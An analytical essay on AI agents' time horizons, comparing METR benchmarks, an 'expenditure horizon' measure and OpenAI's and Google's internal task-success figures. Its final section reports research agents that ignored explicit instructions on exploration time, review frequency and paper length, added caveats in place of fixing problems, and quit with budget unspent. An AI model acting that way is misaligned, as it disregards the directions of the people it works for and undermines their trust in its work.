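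The assessment is also evidence against a fixed link between compute and progress. If Anthropic's models improved faster without faster growth in training compute, Whitfill and colleagues' constant c must have risen, unless compute for experiments grew much faster. METR saw no clear limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the investigation.

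### What a long run costs

A horizon trend can also continue because people let agents spend more. METR (2026) points out that the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify a budget for either the agents or the people they are compared with. This matters a great deal if an agent keeps improving its result as its cost approaches a person's wages, but little if it stops making progress long before then.

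In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the most active contributors and using a language model to assess the effort behind every entry. Both methods gave estimates of around 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

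METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. The agents worked for up to five days with 32 graphics processors. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would be cheaper. Some of the agents' apparent gains came from random variation, so METR retested their solutions. It found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no gains, so their expenditure horizon is zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

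Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5 per cent. At the assumed rate, a person with $10,000 would have achieved a 4 per cent speed-up. The competition's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. He described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

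| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes the horizon by a factor of 59 for GPT-5.5 and 120 for Opus 4.8. The measure is more useful for comparing models under the same assumption than for estimating when an agent becomes too expensive.

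For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same speed-up, at least into the thousands of dollars, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the one before. If part of the growth in time horizons came from larger budgets, sustaining that part will become expensive. Better models can offset this by achieving more with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In Prime Intellect's runs, Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap, about twice as much as Opus 4.8, though those results aren't in dollars.

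The small expenditure horizons don't contradict the large speed-up at Anthropic, because METR's speedrun agents worked alone, whereas AI at Anthropic mostly helped human researchers. Working autonomously on month-long tasks is more like the speedrun test. At $150 an hour, a work month of human labour costs about $25,000, but on the speedrun problem Opus 4.8 stopped being cheaper than human labour at $3,300, the price of 22 human hours.

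## Comparing the trend with real work inside companies

OpenAI and Google now publish figures on how often AI agents complete tasks that the companies' own researchers give them, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. These figures are the most direct evidence so far on the last of the six premises, that success on separate test tasks means an agent can work autonomously for a day. The agents do much worse on this work than one would expect from METR's chart, but it is hard to say how much worse because the companies and METR measure task length and success differently.

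### Why a workday is not one eight-hour task

An eight-hour task in METR's suite comes with instructions and a fixed standard for success, which few working days have. A researcher at an AI company might decide in the morning which of three experiments gets the available computing power, explain her choice to a colleague, restart a training run that crashed, and then worry that one of the results looks too good. None of these takes eight hours by itself. Choosing the experiment might take her only ten minutes, so a scale based on hours gives it almost no weight, but if she chooses wrong, the rest of the day may be wasted however well she works.

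Soon after METR published its first results, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, asked why models with a horizon of about an hour had not automated most work that takes people an hour or less. Most emails take far less time than that, and language models write plausible ones in seconds, yet people still write their own. Part of the answer is that horizons differ between fields. Epoch cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which computers of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days when measured on chess instead of software. Another reason is that many jobs need a success rate far above 50%.

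Real tasks also come bundled with other tasks and depend on things the model doesn't know. The essay describes some emails its author received and what stood in the way of automating the replies. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the author wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what was said in an earlier conversation. People who asked for advice about Epoch's line of work wanted to hear from someone who knew what it was like. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording conversations for it to use later raises privacy and security problems, and many people would have to get used to the idea. A colleague picks up most of this context over months without anyone writing it down.

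A model that can do each small piece of a day's work can't necessarily do the whole day's work. Each piece depends on what happened in the others, and when the final result is wrong, it is hard to tell which piece caused the trouble. The essay calls it absurd to conclude that a model able to do every one-second task could in principle do any job, just because every job is a long series of seconds. Lee adds that people at work sometimes don't know what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

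### What OpenAI recorded

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. The company grouped these tasks by estimates of how long a person would need, whereas most of METR's task lengths are measured times. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes the agents look better, because they tend to do best on work with a clear outcome.

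A success in the September figures could include human help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI published success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but the success rate is still low. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, implies a success rate of about 70% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers saw half that rate six months after Mythos came out.

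If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), a logistic curve through the two October figures falls to 50 per cent at about 2.2 hours. On its original suite, METR estimated almost the same horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, for GPT-5 in August 2025. By this rough measure, the agents of October 2026 did about as well on OpenAI's research tasks as the best models had done on METR's tasks 14 months earlier.

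OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35 per cent success rate on tasks of less than a day, because that rate counts only success without human direction, which OpenAI's definition allows. An agent that finishes three days' work after someone has corrected it four times could qualify as an intern without showing that it can do three days' work by itself.

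### Which work the agents can do

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines success rates from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rates cover broad categories of work, and others cover particular jobs.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
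| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. Writing this code comes last, which is surprising because AI companies have worked hardest to improve their models at coding. One likely reason is that the code has to fit into a large system that other people maintain and depend on.

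A day of research often requires several of these kinds of work in a row. For example, a researcher might want an agent to change the serving code, launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results. If each step succeeded independently at the rate in the table, the agent would complete all four without help about 4 per cent of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because an agent that understands a project well enough to complete the first step is probably more likely to complete the others. The rates also average over tasks of different lengths. Still, the example shows how an agent can be useful for most parts of a day's work but rarely complete the whole day's work without help.

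A Russian article about the November figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, adds that agents succeeded at 72 per cent of technical questions but only 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and evaluating models. It reports that people supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, while some who worked on the first stage had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure how long that would last.

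The agents hardly take part in deciding what to do. For its September post, OpenAI classified the text its coding agents produced. It used a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up very little of their output.

AI agents have taken over some work that used to need an experienced colleague. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This work depends on knowing the company's own systems, so a lack of context is not always an obstacle. Agents that can search a company's code and documents can learn some of what would take a newcomer weeks.

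OpenAI's researchers also value the agents highly. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the median researcher's agents did use $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That would pay for 16 hours of human labour at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. Agents can evidently be worth a lot to a company while failing most tasks of four to eight hours, because researchers can choose what to hand over, step in when something goes wrong, and run several agents at once.

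The company measures this activity in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of agent running time. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much human work they replaced.

### Google's figures

Google released the same kind of data with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. Co-founder Sergey Brin said at the time that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on the model, concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that the end-to-end process has not accelerated significantly.

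The press account *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's code, but that in September agents handled only 11.9 per cent of pull requests entirely by themselves, up from 7.5 per cent in April. The rest still needed edits by a person. People also choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training fails.

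The gap between 75 and 12 per cent shows how a popular statistic, the share of code written by AI, can mislead. A company can truthfully say that AI writes most of its code while people still have to work on nearly nine out of ten changes.

Google's conclusion about acceleration, which draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, is less secure than these counts. The company's index of Gemini's progress has risen about 30 per cent faster since April 2026 than before, but the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't settle whether progress has accelerated. Argon is above the trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing power.

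Other parts of the report are hard for outsiders to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reviews the 217-page report and the much shorter model card, and complains that he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

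He compares these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a newer model's index score gives an estimated horizon. For OpenAI, the estimate is about nine hours, 33 times as long as Naam's figure of 16 minutes for its researchers. For Google, it is about six hours, 41 times as long as his figure of nine minutes for its researchers. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

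Naam accepts that the charts may correctly describe performance on benchmarks. He also credits METR and the scenario with allowing for a gap, since a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. But he objects that the gap is much larger than tenfold and is growing.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay the extrapolated dates, by about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 110 days. The claim that the gap is growing is therefore more important. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Google published data for only one period, so the evidence for a growing gap depends on OpenAI's data.

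### How much of the gap is real

Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. METR estimates the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. A fair comparison would probably give a larger gap, because OpenAI's researchers had stronger models by October, but a good part of the factor of 33 comes from converting index scores into hours.

The two sides also measure different people's time. METR's contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers who knew the code. If OpenAI's time estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's systems, a task rated at 16 minutes might take a contractor 80 to 109 minutes. Nine hours would then be about five to seven times as long as the task, instead of 33 times. This explanation works best for short tasks, where an extra hour spent learning the code makes the most difference. With an hour or so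 added, OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would still be far below the work week that journalists reported for GPT-6 Astra.

The claim about growth depends on the chosen success rate. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two published figures gives the following lengths:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 h | 5.7 h | 3.8 months |
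| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents could do at a 35 per cent success rate grew almost as fast as METR's horizons, which doubled every 3.6 months according to METR's November estimate, but the length they could do at an 80 per cent success rate hardly grew. The same agents can therefore appear to be keeping up with the trend or falling far behind it, depending on the success rate used.

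The last row is also the least certain. All four published success rates are below 50 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent means extending the October curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the two-to-four-hour group. Naam's estimate may be better founded, because OpenAI's charts cover more groups than these two. The close match with his 16 minutes is partly luck, because he also adjusted for flawed tasks, and that adjustment can change the result considerably. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible for anyone, the October curve for the remaining tasks would have an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, and if a fifth were impossible, 44 minutes.

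Even so, the slow growth of the 80% horizon may have a real cause. Agents can fail a short task because the request was unclear, because they lacked a fact everyone on the team knew, or because they do that kind of work badly. Getting better at long series of steps won't necessarily make these failures less common. The failures would hold down the 80% horizon while success on longer tasks kept rising, which is the pattern in the table.

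The difference between the rows becomes very large when extrapolated. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a workday in the summer of 2027, about a year and a half after the 50% horizon on METR's tasks did. With a doubling time of 19 months, the 80% horizon would reach a workday in 2034, while with METR's 110 days it would do so in the spring of 2028. Two months of data are a poor basis for any of these dates, particularly 2034.

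OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and the company warns that their choices may change as models improve, according to the Russian article on its November data. Suppose that in March they delegate only tidy tasks of a certain length, and agents complete 40 per cent of them. By October agents complete 70 per cent of the tidy tasks, so the researchers start delegating untidy ones too. If untidy tasks make up half of the total and agents complete only 10 per cent of them, the overall success rate is still 40 per cent, so the chart shows no progress even though the agents have improved a great deal.

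This is a good reply to Naam if researchers have been handing over harder work. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. But each group contains only tasks of similar length, so the comparison would be distorted only if tasks of the same length had become harder. OpenAI also found especially large increases in technical help and monitoring between January and August, and those are the jobs its agents do best. A shift towards them would raise the average success rate even if the models stayed the same, and the true gap would then be growing faster than Naam thinks.

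A company could measure the effect by giving each new model the same sample of its researchers' tasks. This would distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in the choice of work, though it wouldn't settle whose working time to use. Until someone does this, the company data are good evidence that agents are much less reliable on real research work than on METR's tasks, but weak evidence of how quickly that difference is changing.

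### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A program scores most of METR's tasks, whereas at work a colleague usually judges the result and may be harder to satisfy. In a METR study using SWE-bench, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Some changes violated the project's conventions, some broke unrelated code, and others didn't fix the bug.

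Halving the success rate can shorten a time horizon by much more than half. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, a model would have to pass the tests every time for half of its work to be acceptable. Its 50% horizon would fall to zero, and only a quarter of its changes would be acceptable at the old 50% horizon. Maintainers probably reject fewer of the simplest fixes, so the real effect should be smaller. But an eight-hour horizon based on automatic tests doesn't mean that a model delivers usable work on half of all eight-hour tasks.

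The rejected changes may still be useful. Reviewers often send back people's first attempts too, and a model might produce an acceptable change after one round of comments. But someone has to write those comments, so even if the model saves time, it can't be left to work alone for a day.

Automatic scoring may also help explain why AI tools slowed software developers down in a randomised trial run by METR, even though many of their tasks took people about an hour, roughly the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2025) suggested that part of the reason was that models do better on tasks a program can evaluate, while much of the work developers want done can't be evaluated that way. This was a hypothesis, and the trial was not designed to separate it from other explanations.

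### Research questions without a published answer

Code review tests whether a model has finished a well-defined job properly. In July 2026, a study by a Princeton team and co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a problem closer to a researcher's whole job, including choosing what to try. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents the results.

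The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then tried to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on AI models and computing power, and they could not look up the answers because the original papers were not online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both.

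The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They used AI tools to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their findings and kept pursuing the same unpromising directions. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

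Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach after months of work on the same question. The agents also received only the questions, without the discussions and failed attempts that had shaped the authors' views.

The rejections by themselves don't contradict METR's trend. If each original paper took about 500 hours of work, or three work months, a model with a 17-hour horizon would succeed about 5 per cent of the time on METR's curve, so one would expect both attempts to fail.

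How the agents failed is more informative about the missing parts of a workday. More time would probably not have saved either paper. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although they could check how much remained and had instructions to use it.
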